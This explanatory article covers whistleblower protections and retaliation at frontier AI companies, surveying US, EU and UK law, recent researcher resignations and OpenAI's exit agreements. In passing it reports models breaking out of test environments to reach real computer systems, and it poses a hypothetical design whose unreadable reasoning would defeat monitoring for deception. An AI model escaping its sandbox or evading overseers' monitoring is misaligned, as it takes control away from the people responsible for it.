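# Retaliation against AI company employees who raise safety concerns

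## What counts as whistleblowing and retaliation at an AI company

A whistleblower is a current or former worker who reports illegal or dangerous conduct to someone able to act on it, inside or outside the organisation. Retaliation is an adverse action that the employer takes because of that report. An adverse action is any step that harms the worker's job, pay, standing or access. Dismissal counts, and a transfer to empty work or an investigation can too. Both ideas developed first in factories, banks and government offices, but they now matter at frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Since 2023, several people have left these companies and publicly warned about the technology. Some AI workers say that an employer punished them for raising a concern, though employers often dispute such accounts.

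### What insiders can see

Most of what the public knows about a frontier AI developer comes from what the company chooses to publish. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which the state's governor requested, cites a 2024 index that scored 14 major developers on openness. They averaged 31% for openness about how they reduce risks and 15% for openness about the effects of their models once in use. A thief who copies a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system, can run the model, but outsiders could not tell whether the leading developers had several of the recommended protections against this.

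Employees can see safety problems because they run the tests for dangerous abilities before a release and read the logs when something goes wrong. They may also know which safeguard was compromised to meet a launch date. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic announced, about a week apart, that their models had broken out of test environments and gained unauthorised access to real computer systems (Huamani, 2026, *‘Gambling with our lives’*, Associated Press). No regulator has routine access to the logs behind such an announcement. Third-party evaluators such as METR, which examine a company's models or safety practices, partly make up for this, but they depend on the access the company grants and on staff who will talk to them frankly.

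Older industries relied on insiders just as heavily. *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies* (Beri and Baker, 2026) examines 30 whistleblowers drawn at random from public lists of notable cases between 1978 and 2020. At least 90% worked for the organisation whose conduct they reported; the two clear exceptions were Harry Markopolos and Erin Brockovich. Between 57% and 67% suffered retaliation. The retaliation figure is not a base rate for AI companies or any other employers, because the lists favour famous cases in which the report succeeded. A worker whose manager quietly fixed or ignored the problem would probably not appear on them.

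### The terms on which AI employees work

Most American workers, including AI researchers, are employed at will, meaning either side may end the job at any time, for any reason or none, unless a contract or law prohibits that reason. An employer therefore doesn't have to prove poor performance to dismiss someone. A whistleblower law prohibits dismissing someone for making a protected report but doesn't restrict other reasons, so these disputes depend heavily on the employer's motive.

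Frontier developers also pay staff partly in equity (shares or share units in the company). Equity vests when the employee has earned it, usually by staying for a set period, and someone who leaves sooner forfeits the unvested part. Anthropic employees must stay six months before any stock vests, according to a former researcher's interview in Axios' *Scoop*. Unvested equity can be worth a lot. Nolan (2026) wrote in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* that Anthropic was reportedly aiming to list its shares as early as mid-October 2026, at a valuation that could approach $2 trillion. Employees may also censor themselves when a model launch or a rise in the company's value rewards the whole staff, according to *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025).

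A confidentiality agreement is a promise not to pass company information to outsiders. It protects trade secrets and, at an AI company, details that would help an attacker. But it can leave honest people unsure what they may tell others, even a reviewer the company has invited in. Some contracts add a non-disparagement clause, which forbids criticism of the employer. In the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, Senator Chuck Grassley said that AI companies' alleged use of restrictive severance and nondisclosure agreements has a chilling effect, meaning that people who haven't been punished stay silent for fear that they will be.

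An employee who gives confidential information to an outsider without permission has leaked it. The leak may also be a protected disclosure, meaning a report that is unlawful to punish because its content, recipient and author meet a law's conditions. Proof of a leak is therefore not enough to show that the company could lawfully punish the employee.

### Four people the word covers

Suppose an engineer learns that her company released a model without a safety test that its own policy requires. She could report this to several people or organizations, and journalists may well call her a whistleblower whichever she chooses.

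An employee who learns that her company skipped a safety test can report it internally, to her manager, a safety team or the board. This keeps confidential information inside the company and reaches people who can fix the problem quickly. But those same people may have skipped the test, and they may write her next performance review.

An employee can report to an authority, such as a regulator or a state attorney general. Unlike a colleague, an official may be able to demand documents. But existing laws tend to protect a report only if it concerns a listed subject and goes through an established channel, as Bommasani and colleagues note. An employee who is mistaken about either can lose that protection.

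An employee who goes to the press can reach the public quickly, but the press can't order the company to fix the problem. She usually has weaker legal protection than if she used other channels, and the company can treat her disclosure as a leak from the first day.

Or she can resign and then speak. Her employer can no longer fire her, but it still has leverage because her confidentiality agreement remains in force and she still needs a reference. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a bill before the U.S. Congress, would therefore forbid discrimination in the terms of "post-employment" as well as employment.

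The same person can report a concern internally at first and take it outside the organisation later. In the sample that Beri and Baker assembled, half of the first reports went to someone inside the organisation, while over 80% of the last ones went outside. Press coverage is therefore a poor guide to when a dispute began, because the internal report that may have provoked the employer can be months old by the time a newspaper has the story.

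### Three resignations in 2026

The exits that drew the most attention in 2026 were of the last kind. The published accounts don't support calling them retaliation, though readers could easily take them for it.

In early September, Jacob Coxon announced on X that he was leaving Anthropic, after about three years in AI research, nearly all of it at OpenAI. He wrote that the two companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives." *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that the post passed 100 million views within days, compared with 6.1 million for a similar message Jan Leike posted when he left OpenAI in May 2024. Neither company immediately responded to the Associated Press, though Anthropic had recently said it was acting to "prioritize safety over speed when the two are in tension."

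Axios called Coxon a whistleblower in its headline. In the interview, he said he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors, but he feared that the pressure to race would lead it to cut corners later. His warning about the industry's direction fits the definition of whistleblowing only loosely, because he did not report a skipped test or a concealed incident. He also did not describe any punishment.

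He left Anthropic after four months, two months before any of his equity would have vested, so he took no Anthropic stock with him. He told Axios that he therefore had nothing to gain from "juicing up Anthropic's valuation", answering the suspicion that warnings of doom are marketing. He was just as critical of OpenAI, where he still holds equity, writing that its staff "have not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes." This makes it less likely that he criticized Anthropic to help a rival. Forfeiting the shares is decent evidence that he meant what he said, but it isn't evidence of retaliation, because by his account the six-month vesting rule applies to employees generally, whatever their views on extinction.

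Two employees who stayed at Anthropic are a better test of its tolerance than Coxon, because they still had jobs there to lose when they spoke. Nolan reported that Evan Hubinger, who leads the alignment science team, and Samuel Marks, who leads the Cognitive Oversight team, both publicly backed parts of Coxon's account. Marks said he spoke in a personal capacity. Hubinger put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade above 10%.

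Mrinank Sharma, the head of Anthropic's Safeguards Research team, left on 9 February with a letter warning colleagues that "the world is in peril" from interconnected crises, including AI and bioweapons. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Anthropic Safeguards Lead Sharma Steps Down Over Values and Risk* reported that he left because he wanted work that better reflected his values. CNN (2026) found no stated reason in the letter, only vague references to the company and a remark on how hard it is to "truly let our values govern our actions." Anthropic told CNN that it was grateful for his research and that he had been neither its head of safety nor in charge of its broader safeguards. The remark about values may allude to something specific, but nobody could investigate it as written.

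Zoë Hitzig resigned from OpenAI on the same Monday, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI researcher quits over slippery slope of ChatGPT ads* (2026). In a New York Times essay that DT Next reprinted, she objected to OpenAI's plan for advertising in ChatGPT. She wrote that users had told the chatbot about their illnesses and marriages because they believed it had no ulterior agenda, and that advertising built on those conversations could manipulate them. She did not think ads were inherently unethical, and she expected the first ones to follow OpenAI's published principles, but she worried that later ones would not. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has defended ads as a way to offer AI to people who cannot afford a subscription. This is a serious disagreement over business strategy, and she does not claim in the essay that OpenAI mistreated her for her objections.

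A resignation can still involve retaliation if a worker quits because the employer made working conditions intolerable in response to the worker's protected activity. This is called constructive discharge. To show it, a worker would need an account of how, before leaving, they made a report, were then treated differently and reached a point where staying was unreasonable. Coxon, Sharma and Hitzig have not published such an account. That is only weak evidence that they have none, since a departing employee might feel bound by contract to keep quiet, but a resignation letter alone is not enough to show constructive discharge.

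### Three questions

The US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), a Labor Department agency, investigates whistleblower complaints under 25 statutes. OSHA's *Elements of a Whistleblower Complaint* (2025) lists four elements common to complaints under all of them: protected activity, employer knowledge, adverse action, and a "nexus" between the activity and the action. Knowledge belongs with the nexus, since an employer can't punish someone for a report it neither knows of nor suspects. Any case therefore raises three questions: whether the activity was protected, whether the employer took adverse action, and whether the two were connected.

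A retaliation claim at an AI company is often weakest on whether the report was protected. Many existing laws protect reports of lawbreaking, but Bommasani and colleagues observe that a company can release a model in breach of its own safety policy without breaking any law. The engineer with the skipped test could therefore be right about the danger and still have no protection. Luskin explains in *What the AI Whistleblower Protection Act Would Mean for Tech Workers* that the Act would narrow this gap by covering people who flag an AI security vulnerability or violation in good faith, without requiring them to prove that anyone broke the law. The Act would also cover former employees and independent contractors.

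OSHA's *Retaliation* defines an adverse action as one that would dissuade a reasonable employee from raising a concern. The test is the likely effect on an ordinary colleague, not the victim's own feelings, and it covers small actions such as leaving someone out of important meetings.

An action counts as retaliation only if the worker's report caused it, and employers rarely say that it did. They give another reason, which the worker calls a pretext, meaning that it is not the real one. The lawsuit *Kim v. xAI* rests on such a claim. In an example from OSHA, a worker tells her employer that she has called the agency about a fire hazard. A few days later, the employer refuses her a shift swap but still lets her colleagues swap. The timing and the unequal treatment are both evidence that the call was the cause, but OSHA writes only that it "appears" to be.

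In a disputed dismissal at OpenAI, only one of the three elements is clear. In February 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that the company had fired Ryan Beiermeister, a senior safety executive, after she opposed an "adult mode" that would allow pornographic content on ChatGPT. OpenAI said it fired her for discriminating against a male employee, which she called "absolutely false". The company also said her firing had nothing to do with any issue she had raised, according to CNN. The firing was plainly an adverse action. It is doubtful that the law protected her objection, because opposing a product plan is not obviously a report of illegal conduct. The two sides contradict each other on why she was fired, and the publicly known sequence of events fits either account. Coxon alleges no adverse action, so the question of cause does not arise in his case.

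### Forms of pressure

Each of these can be retaliation, and most can also have an innocent explanation.

- Dismissal: the employer ends the job.
- Demotion or loss of pay: the worker keeps the job on worse terms.
- Reassignment: the worker moves to a less desirable post, or to one with little to do.
- Isolation: managers or colleagues shut the worker out of meetings, projects or conversation.
- False criticism: a manager invents or inflates complaints about performance.
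- Leak investigation: the company hunts for whoever passed information out, an issue in the OpenAI dismissals of October 2026.
- Device search: investigators examine the worker's phone or laptop.
- Clearance review: officials reconsider the worker's access to classified information.
- Threats: the employer warns of a lawsuit, lost equity, or a call to the police or immigration authorities.
- Blacklisting: a former employer interferes with the worker's search for another job.
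- Constructive discharge: the employer makes the job intolerable until the worker quits.

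## Which safety reports the law protects

These forms of pressure are unlawful retaliation when a statute protects the report that provoked them. Each statute has its own rules for who may report, what the report must be about and who must receive it.

### Dangerous but lawful

The law usually protects a report only if it concerns lawbreaking. This is the condition AI workers are most likely to fail, because much of what worries them breaks no law. Thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind made this complaint in a June 2024 open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) give a newer example in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*. In one of the test break-outs of summer 2026, an OpenAI model reached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. They write that if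 an employee had foreseen this and warned a government body, it is unclear whether current law would have protected her at all.

The uncertainty arises because there is no single federal whistleblower statute. The Whistleblower Protection Act of 1989 covers reports of a "substantial and specific danger" to the public, but only from government employees. For private employees, Congress has passed separate laws for separate kinds of wrongdoing, such as securities fraud, and an AI safety warning usually falls outside all of them. The problem is older than AI. In a letter published by Senator Grassley's office, 22 advocacy groups wrote that past disclosures by technology workers often concerned conduct that was "dangerous but not yet illegal".

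The narrow rule is easier for judges to apply, because they can look up whether a statute forbids a practice but have no text to consult on whether a model is too dangerous to release. If every warning of danger were protected, a company might face a lawsuit each time it overruled a worried engineer and later fired her for something else. Any law that protects reports of danger must therefore define how much danger is enough, and the laws below do this quite differently.

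For example, a researcher at a large frontier developer might learn that its next model will reason in strings of numbers instead of readable sentences. Overseers currently check a model's written reasoning for signs of deception, which they couldn't do under the new design. She believes the model will be impossible to monitor, but no law forbids the design. She could tell her manager, an attorney general, a third-party evaluator or a reporter.

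### California's two laws

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta all have their headquarters in California, where the main general protection is section 1102.5 of the Labor Code. It covers an employee who has reasonable cause to believe, even mistakenly, that her information shows a violation of a federal or state statute, or of a federal, state or local rule. She may tell a government or law enforcement agency, a person with authority over her, or a colleague with authority to investigate or correct the violation. The section also forbids punishing an employee because the employer thinks she may report. An employee who wins can recover her losses and attorney's fees, and the employer may owe a penalty of up to $10,000 for each violation.

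The section doesn't apply to an employer's action against an employee who breaches the confidentiality of trade secrets. This exception matters a good deal at an AI company, because the design of an unreleased model is about as clear a trade secret as a company can have. The employer can argue that the exception applies even when the report concerns a real crime, though how far that argument would succeed against someone who went only to a state agency is open to dispute. The researcher in the example has no violation to report, so the section wouldn't protect her even without the exception.

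SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect in January 2026. It applies to developers that have trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. The act protects reports of danger as well as lawbreaking, but it covers few people. A "covered employee" must be responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. Someone who tests models for dangerous abilities easily qualifies, but an engineer who maintains the training cluster probably doesn't, even if she is the first to notice a problem. The act doesn't cover contractors.

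The danger also has to be very large. The employee needs reasonable cause to believe that the developer's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety resulting from a "catastrophic risk". The act defines this as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must also take one of these forms:

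- The model gives expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.
- The model carries out a cyberattack, or what would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, with no meaningful human oversight.
- The model evades the control of its developer or user.

The researcher would base her claim on loss of control. A model that nobody can monitor has not yet evaded anyone's control, so she would have to explain how the lack of monitoring could lead to that and why the harm could be as large as the act requires. She could do this in good faith and still lose if a court found her reasoning too speculative to count as reasonable cause. She would have little guidance because the act is less than a year old.

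SB 53 protects a covered employee who reports a catastrophic danger or a breach of the act's own rules. Sayidali and colleagues criticise the act for protecting safety disclosures only above the catastrophic threshold, but that threshold applies only to reports of danger. A large frontier developer, meaning one with annual revenue above $500 million, must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and comply with it. If the developer promises in its framework that staff will monitor the model's reasoning, dropping the monitoring breaks the act. Because the act is a state statute, section 1102.5 would also protect an employee outside the safety teams who reported the breach.

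This narrows but doesn't close the gap between safety policy and law that Bommasani and colleagues described. The company writes the framework and may change it as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. A worker's protection can therefore depend on the wording of a document her employer controls.

SB 53 lets a covered employee take either kind of report to the state Attorney General, a federal authority, a person with authority over her, or another covered employee who can investigate or correct the problem. If the company retaliates, she can ask a court for an early order to stop it, and she can recover attorney's fees if she wins. From 2027 the Attorney General must publish a yearly summary of such reports with the names removed.

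Large developers must also run an anonymous internal channel. An employee may use it on a good-faith belief, which is a lower standard than reasonable cause. The company must send her monthly updates on its investigation and response, so the channel has to carry messages both ways without identifying her. Officers and directors, except any whom a report accuses, must receive the reports and responses at least quarterly, so that a middle manager can't bury a complaint. Anonymity protects people less in a small team. If five people know about a new design and one of them has argued against it for weeks, the company can easily guess who reported it.

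Two more AI laws that California passed in September 2026, SB 813 and AB 1405, create state frameworks for certifying independent AI evaluators and registering AI auditors, according to *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Certifying evaluators does not protect employees who speak to them, and SB 53 does not list evaluators among the recipients of protected reports. Another new law, SB 947, forbids employers to leave discipline and firing decisions to AI alone, whether or not the worker has reported anything.

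### New York and Illinois

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, also sets safety duties for frontier developers. Unlike SB 53, it has no whistleblower section, but section 740 of the state's Labor Law already protects reports of a "substantial and specific danger to the public health or safety", whether or not anyone broke a law. The section covers employees, former employees and many independent contractors. It doesn't require that fifty people be at risk or that the worker belong to a safety team.

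The New York researcher may report to a supervisor or to a public body, such as a law enforcement agency. Before going to a public body, she must normally make a good-faith effort to tell a supervisor, so that the company has a chance to correct the problem. She can skip this step in some cases, such as when she reasonably believes that telling a supervisor would lead to evidence being destroyed. Remedies include reinstatement, lost pay, a civil penalty of up to $10,000 and, for wilful or malicious retaliation, punitive damages.

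Sayidali and colleagues single out New York as the exception among states that mostly protect reports of illegality, but Illinois is also an exception. Since January 2025, the Illinois Whistleblower Act has protected an employee who tells a government agency or a supervisor about a practice that she believes in good faith poses a substantial and specific danger to employees, public health or safety. The act also covers reports to a supervisor at an organisation that has a contract with her employer. That might include a third-party evaluator hired by an AI developer, though nobody appears to have tested that reading on an AI company. The act also protects reports of breaches of SB 315, the state's own frontier AI law, because they are violations of state law, regardless of what SB 315 itself adds for AI workers.

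Congress could still change state protections. The FRONTIER Act, a House bill, would federalise the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois, according to the office of its co-author Lori Trahan (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). By December, Trahan was reworking the bill to displace only state AI laws less strict than the federal one (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). The difference is considerable for employees in California, because the earlier version would have federalised SB 53, which includes whistleblower terms.

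### When a safety problem is also a securities problem

Federal securities law offers AI workers indirect protection. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 protects employees who report what they reasonably believe to be mail, wire, bank or securities fraud, a breach of Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) rules, or a violation of other federal laws against shareholder fraud. They may report to a federal agency, a member or committee of Congress, a supervisor, or a colleague with authority to investigate. An employee who faces retaliation has 180 days to complain to the Labor Department and can win reinstatement, back pay with interest, and compensation for other losses.

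Sarbanes-Oxley applies mainly to companies whose securities are registered for public trading, such as Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta. It would apply to Anthropic once the company registered its shares for the listing it was reportedly planning.

The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 has more generous remedies. A worker can go straight to federal court and recover double back pay. But in *Digital Realty Trust v. Somers* (2018), the Supreme Court held unanimously that the Act's protection against retaliation covers only people who have reported to the SEC. Paul Somers, a vice president at a property company, said that it had fired him shortly after he reported suspected securities violations to senior management. He had not told the SEC, so he could not use Dodd-Frank. Sarbanes-Oxley does protect internal reports, but he had missed its 180-day deadline.

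Somers raised a problem internally first, as most companies ask their staff to do. If an AI company employee does the same, that report alone doesn't qualify her for protection under Dodd-Frank, and the shorter deadline for filing a complaint under Sarbanes-Oxley runs from the retaliation.

Neither act covers a dangerous design as such. The researcher would need to connect it to something the company had told investors. If the company had assured them that it could monitor all its models, and she had good reason to think this was false, her report might describe securities fraud. Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026) notes that the SEC has already charged two investment advisers with overstating their use of AI, and that both cases settled. Because this route depends on fraud, a company that makes few promises about safety is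 less exposed to it.

### Europe and the United Kingdom

The EU Whistleblower Directive of 2019 protects reports about breaches of listed areas of EU law. Since 2 August 2026 it has covered breaches of the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence. The Directive defines a breach more broadly than American law does, including conduct that defeats the object or purpose of the rules as well as unlawful conduct. The AI Act requires providers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and mitigate systemic risks. An employee could argue that a model nobody can monitor defeats the purpose of that duty, even if no article of the Act mentions readable reasoning.

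The directive also covers more people than most American statutes: employees, contractors, shareholders, trainees, job applicants and former staff. They need reasonable grounds to believe that what they report is true. They may use the company's internal channel or go straight to a public authority. The AI Office, the European Commission body that supervises general-purpose models, opened an online reporting tool in November 2025. The tool accepts reports in any official EU language and lets officials send questions to people who report anonymously.

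The directive can also protect a worker who goes to the press, which US law rarely does. Usually she must first have reported to an authority that took no appropriate action within three months, or six in some cases. She may go public at once if she reasonably believes that the breach poses an imminent or manifest danger to the public interest, or that the authority is unlikely to deal with it. National laws set the details of the remedies, which must include full compensation. These remedies are most useful to people who work in Europe. A researcher in San Francisco can report to the AI Office, but she would probably struggle to challenge a California dismissal in a European court.

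In the United Kingdom, the Public Interest Disclosure Act 1998 can protect a worker who reports a danger even if nothing illegal has happened. The worker must reasonably believe that the disclosure is in the public interest and tends to show one of several kinds of wrongdoing or harm, one of which is that somebody's health or safety is "likely" to be endangered. In *Kraus v Penna* (2004), an appeal tribunal interpreted "likely", in a neighbouring part of the same provision, as more probable than not. That could be a serious obstacle for warnings about AI, because a researcher who thinks that a design has a 5% chance of causing a disaster would have trouble meeting that test.

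British law protects workers most readily when they report a concern to their employer. Reports to officially listed regulators must meet somewhat stricter conditions. A worker who tells anyone else, including an evaluator or a journalist, is generally protected only if she is not acting for personal gain, has a good reason for going beyond her employer or a regulator, and makes a choice that is reasonable in the circumstances. Tribunals can award unlimited compensation.

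### The AI Whistleblower Protection Act

The *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (S. 1792), a U.S. Senate bill, would give private-sector AI workers federal protection when they report dangers. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced it in May 2025 with two other Republicans and three Democrats. It borrows heavily from the securities laws. It would protect internal reports, as Sarbanes-Oxley does, which avoids the result in *Digital Realty*, and it would offer double back pay, as Dodd-Frank does.

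The bill extends to contractors and former staff, and it defines an employer as anyone in commerce who pays a covered person for work. That definition could protect a nurse who reports a dangerous diagnostic system at her hospital, so it is wider than Legal 500's description of the bill as protecting people at AI companies.

A protected report must concern an "AI security vulnerability" or an "AI violation". An AI security vulnerability is a lapse in security that could let someone steal or otherwise acquire AI technology at or beyond the current state of the art. An AI violation is either a breach of federal law connected with AI or a "failure to appropriately respond to a substantial and specific danger" to public safety, public health or national security. The worker needs only to reasonably believe that the conduct fits one of these definitions. Breaches of state law are not included,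 so someone who reported a violation of SB 53 would have to show that it was also a failure to respond to such a danger.

Read strictly, the bill protects employees who disclose a failure to respond to a danger, although Sayidali and colleagues say it protects those who disclose the danger itself. When the researcher first tells her manager about the new design, the company may not have failed at anything, because nobody had warned it before. A sympathetic court would probably treat adopting the design as the failure, but an employer's lawyer would argue that she had only expressed a view about a plan. Congress could remove the doubt by adding a few words to cover disclosures of a danger.

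The bill protects reports to the Attorney General or an appropriate regulatory official, a regulatory or law enforcement agency, any member or committee of Congress, a supervisor, or someone else working for the employer who has authority to investigate or act. It also protects testimony and help with official investigations. It doesn't mention journalists or outside evaluators. An evaluator under contract could conceivably count as someone "working for the employer", but that reading is a stretch because an outside evaluator's value lies in its independence.

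An employer could not fire, demote, suspend, threaten, blacklist, harass or otherwise discriminate against a worker for a protected report. A worker who faced such retaliation would complain to the Labor Department. If the department had not issued a final decision after 180 days, she could take the case to a federal court and ask for a jury. If she won, she would get her job back with the seniority she would have had, twice her lost pay with interest, and compensation, including her legal costs. No contract could waive these rights, and an arbitration clause could not prevent her from using this process.

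The six-year time limit reported in Legal 500 applies only to the lawsuit. The bill allows a worker to sue within six years of the retaliation or three years of learning the relevant facts, with an outer limit of ten years. Before suing, however, she must complain to the Labor Department, and the bill adopts the procedure of a federal aviation law for that complaint, including its burdens of proof. The aviation law gives workers 90 days to complain. The bill doesn't set a longer period, so someone who spent four months negotiating a severance package might already have lost her claim.

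Sayidali and colleagues call the bill the strongest proposal so far, though they think it doesn't address some of the pressures that keep AI insiders quiet. Legal 500 notes that it offers no financial reward, whereas the SEC pays people whose information leads to large penalties. Reinstatement and double pay are worth less to someone who expects never to work in the industry again, so a reward might persuade some people to report when the bill's protections would not. A reward might also encourage weak reports, and if the conduct was dangerous but lawful, nobody would have paid a fine, so it isn't clear where the money would come from.

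Employers are most likely to complain that "substantial and specific danger" is too vague to follow. Sayidali and colleagues answer that federal law has used this standard for decades and that courts have not required a catastrophe before an employee may speak. The case of Teresa Chambers partly supports their answer. She lost her job as chief of the United States Park Police after telling *The Washington Post* that understaffing put the public at risk. A federal appeals court considered how likely the harm was, how soon it might happen and how serious it would be. The disaster the AI researcher warns of would be serious enough, but she may struggle to show that it is likely or near, because experts disagree about both.

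Chambers also shows how much narrower the bill is than the law for federal employees, who can generally report a danger to the press as long as the information is not classified and no statute forbids its release. S. 1792 uses the same test for the danger but doesn't protect AI workers who report it to the press.

Grassley tried to pass the bill by unanimous consent in late September 2026, before Congress went into recess, according to Legal 500. Under this procedure, the Senate approves a bill without a recorded vote unless a senator objects. The attempt failed. Lau and colleagues report that Republican senators blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills that month, but Legal 500 doesn't identify who stopped Grassley's. Because a single senator can block a bill this way, the failure is weak evidence of how a vote would have gone.

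The bill was still pending in early November. The Senate had sent it to the Committee on Health, Education, Labor and Pensions, whose chairman, Bill Cassidy, received the letter from the 22 advocacy groups. In June 2026 Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly identical terms as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which was supposed to be a quicker route because Congress almost always passes that bill. But a vote to begin debate on the defence bill failed in July by 50 to 46, over Iran and the level of spending, and the Senate had not taken it up by November, as MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension* reports.

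If the bill does not pass before this Congress ends in early January 2027, it will expire and someone will have to reintroduce it. Democrats won majorities in both houses in November, but the change of control need not hurt the bill, because three of its six original sponsors are Democrats.

### Who can hear the warning

The table below applies each law to the researcher. It assumes that she works where that law applies, that her job includes assessing catastrophic risk, and that the design breaks no rule or promise. "Yes" means she has a good argument for protection, though an employer could still contest it.

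| Law | Her manager | An attorney general | A third-party evaluator | A reporter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California Labor Code 1102.5 | No, she reports no violation | No, for the same reason | No | No |
| California SB 53 | Yes, if she reasonably sees a catastrophic risk | Yes, on the same condition, if it is California's | No | No |
| Sarbanes-Oxley | No, unless the company misled investors | No, unless the company misled investors and she tells the federal one | No | No |
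| Dodd-Frank | No | No, she must report a securities violation to the SEC | No | No |
| New York Labor Law 740 | Yes, if the danger is substantial and specific | Yes, normally after telling a supervisor | No | No |
| Illinois Whistleblower Act | Yes, if the danger is substantial and specific | Yes, on the same condition | Possibly, if it has a contract with the company | No |
| EU Whistleblower Directive | Only if the design defeats the purpose of the AI Act | Same condition, to the AI Office or a national authority | No, unless it runs the company's reporting channel | Same condition, and usually only after an authority fails to act |
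| UK Public Interest Disclosure Act | Yes, if harm to someone is likely | Only if the official is on the list of regulators for the subject | Only on stricter conditions | Only on stricter conditions |
| AI Whistleblower Protection Act (not yet law) | Probably, if the company is failing to respond to the danger | Yes, on the same condition | Doubtful | No |

Small changes in the facts would change which laws protect her. If the company had promised readable reasoning in its published framework, both California laws would protect a report to her manager or to the state Attorney General. If she trained models and had no responsibility for risk, SB 53 would no longer protect her reports of danger, but section 1102.5 would still protect a report of the broken promise. If she were a contractor, she would probably lose the protection of both California laws, but New York law would still cover her.

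The laws' treatment of reports to outside evaluators is the hardest to defend. Evaluators look for the kind of problem a researcher would report, and they understand the technical question better than most officials would. They usually work under confidentiality agreements, so telling one puts fewer secrets at risk than telling a newspaper. Yet most of these laws treat evaluators and newspapers alike, because legislators wrote the lists of recipients with supervisors and public authorities in mind. A researcher who wants legal protection would therefore do better to report to an attorney general's office, which may have nobody who can judge the concern, than to the evaluator already testing the model.

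An employee can also raise her concern with several people. If she reports it to the Attorney General and later talks to a journalist, her earlier report is still protected. But the company can then say that it fired her for talking to the journalist.

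## Contracts that restrict what employees may say

These laws rarely protect a conversation with a journalist or an outside evaluator, so the employee's contracts largely decide what it could cost her.

Suppose a former employee thinks that her old company's published safety report is misleading. If she supports this with test results she saw at work, she breaks her confidentiality agreement. If she relies only on the published report, she may still break a non-disparagement clause, which forbids criticism even when it is based on public information. An equity-forfeiture clause can make either breach very expensive by letting the company cancel or take back shares, sometimes including vested ones. These terms can keep her quiet even if the company never dismisses or contacts her. If the contract is itself confidential, she can't explain her silence, and outsiders may assume that she has no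 complaint.

### OpenAI's exit agreement

The letter at the front of OpenAI's (2024) exit papers required departing employees with vested units, the company's form of employee equity, to sign a "release of claims" within 60 days to keep them. The contract itself, called a General Release, lapsed if the employee didn't sign it within seven days.

The employee's only benefit from signing was keeping the units she had already earned. In return she gave up her legal claims against OpenAI, including claims for retaliation, as far as the law allowed. She also promised, with no end date, not to make disparaging statements "in a manner reasonably calculated to harm OpenAI's reputation". She could disclose the terms only to her lawyer, tax adviser, accountant and immediate family, and she was liable if any of them talked. If she broke the agreement, OpenAI could claim damages, its legal fees and the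 equity.

A release of claims normally prevents a lawsuit and doesn't restrict criticism, so an employee who had read only the letter would have had little reason to expect a lifelong ban on disparaging the company.

The contract allowed former staff to give information to any state or federal agency, but its ban on disparagement had no exception for true statements. *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI* (2024), which Adam Scholl co-wrote for the online forum LessWrong, interpreted the contract as also forbidding anything that might damage the company's finances. Jacob Hilton, a former OpenAI researcher, argued that the relevant clause only stopped people from stealing OpenAI's business relationships. The clause's wording fits his reading better, since it lists employees, suppliers, investors and similar contacts.

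### Kokotajlo's refusal and the company's reversal

Daniel Kokotajlo worked on forecasting in OpenAI's governance and safety teams for two years and announced his resignation on LessWrong in April 2024. According to AIWI's *Right to Warn & Daniel Kokotajlo*, a case study by an organisation that supports AI whistleblowers, he disclosed on 11 May that he had refused to sign the exit agreement. The equity at stake was about 85% of his family's net worth, which news outlets put at $1.7 million to $2 million. He wrote that he wanted to remain able to criticise the company, although he didn't yet know what he would want to say. He was still bound by the confidentiality agreement he had signed when he joined.

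On 17 May, Kelsey Piper described the exit terms in Vox. In a passage Futurism quoted, she wrote that even acknowledging the agreement's existence would violate it. According to AIWI, she later said that OpenAI contacted Kokotajlo within three hours of publication. On 18 May, Sam Altman apologised on X, saying that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and that he had not known about the provision.

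Vox then published documents that made the second claim harder to believe. In April 2023, Altman had signed papers that gave the holding company managing employee equity broad power to cancel vested units. His signature shows he approved the papers, though executives do sign long documents without reading every clause. In April 2025, Todor Markov, a former OpenAI researcher, accused Altman in a court declaration of having lied to staff about how much he knew. *12 former OpenAI employees asked to be heard in Elon Musk’s lawsuit* (Goldman, 2025) reported that OpenAI did not comment directly on the allegations about Altman. Markov worked for Anthropic, a competitor, but he said that much of his savings was in OpenAI equity and that he could lose a lot of money if Musk won.

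Even if OpenAI had never taken back vested equity, as Altman claimed, former staff could still have been under pressure. Vox reported that after one of them refused to sign and consulted a lawyer, OpenAI stopped threatening to cancel his units but told him that people who didn't sign could not take part in future tender offers, the occasional sales where holders of private shares can cash out. He would have kept his equity but might have been unable to sell it for years. OpenAI told Vox that former employees had historically been able to sell at the same price wherever they worked, which didn't address the threat to those who refused to sign.

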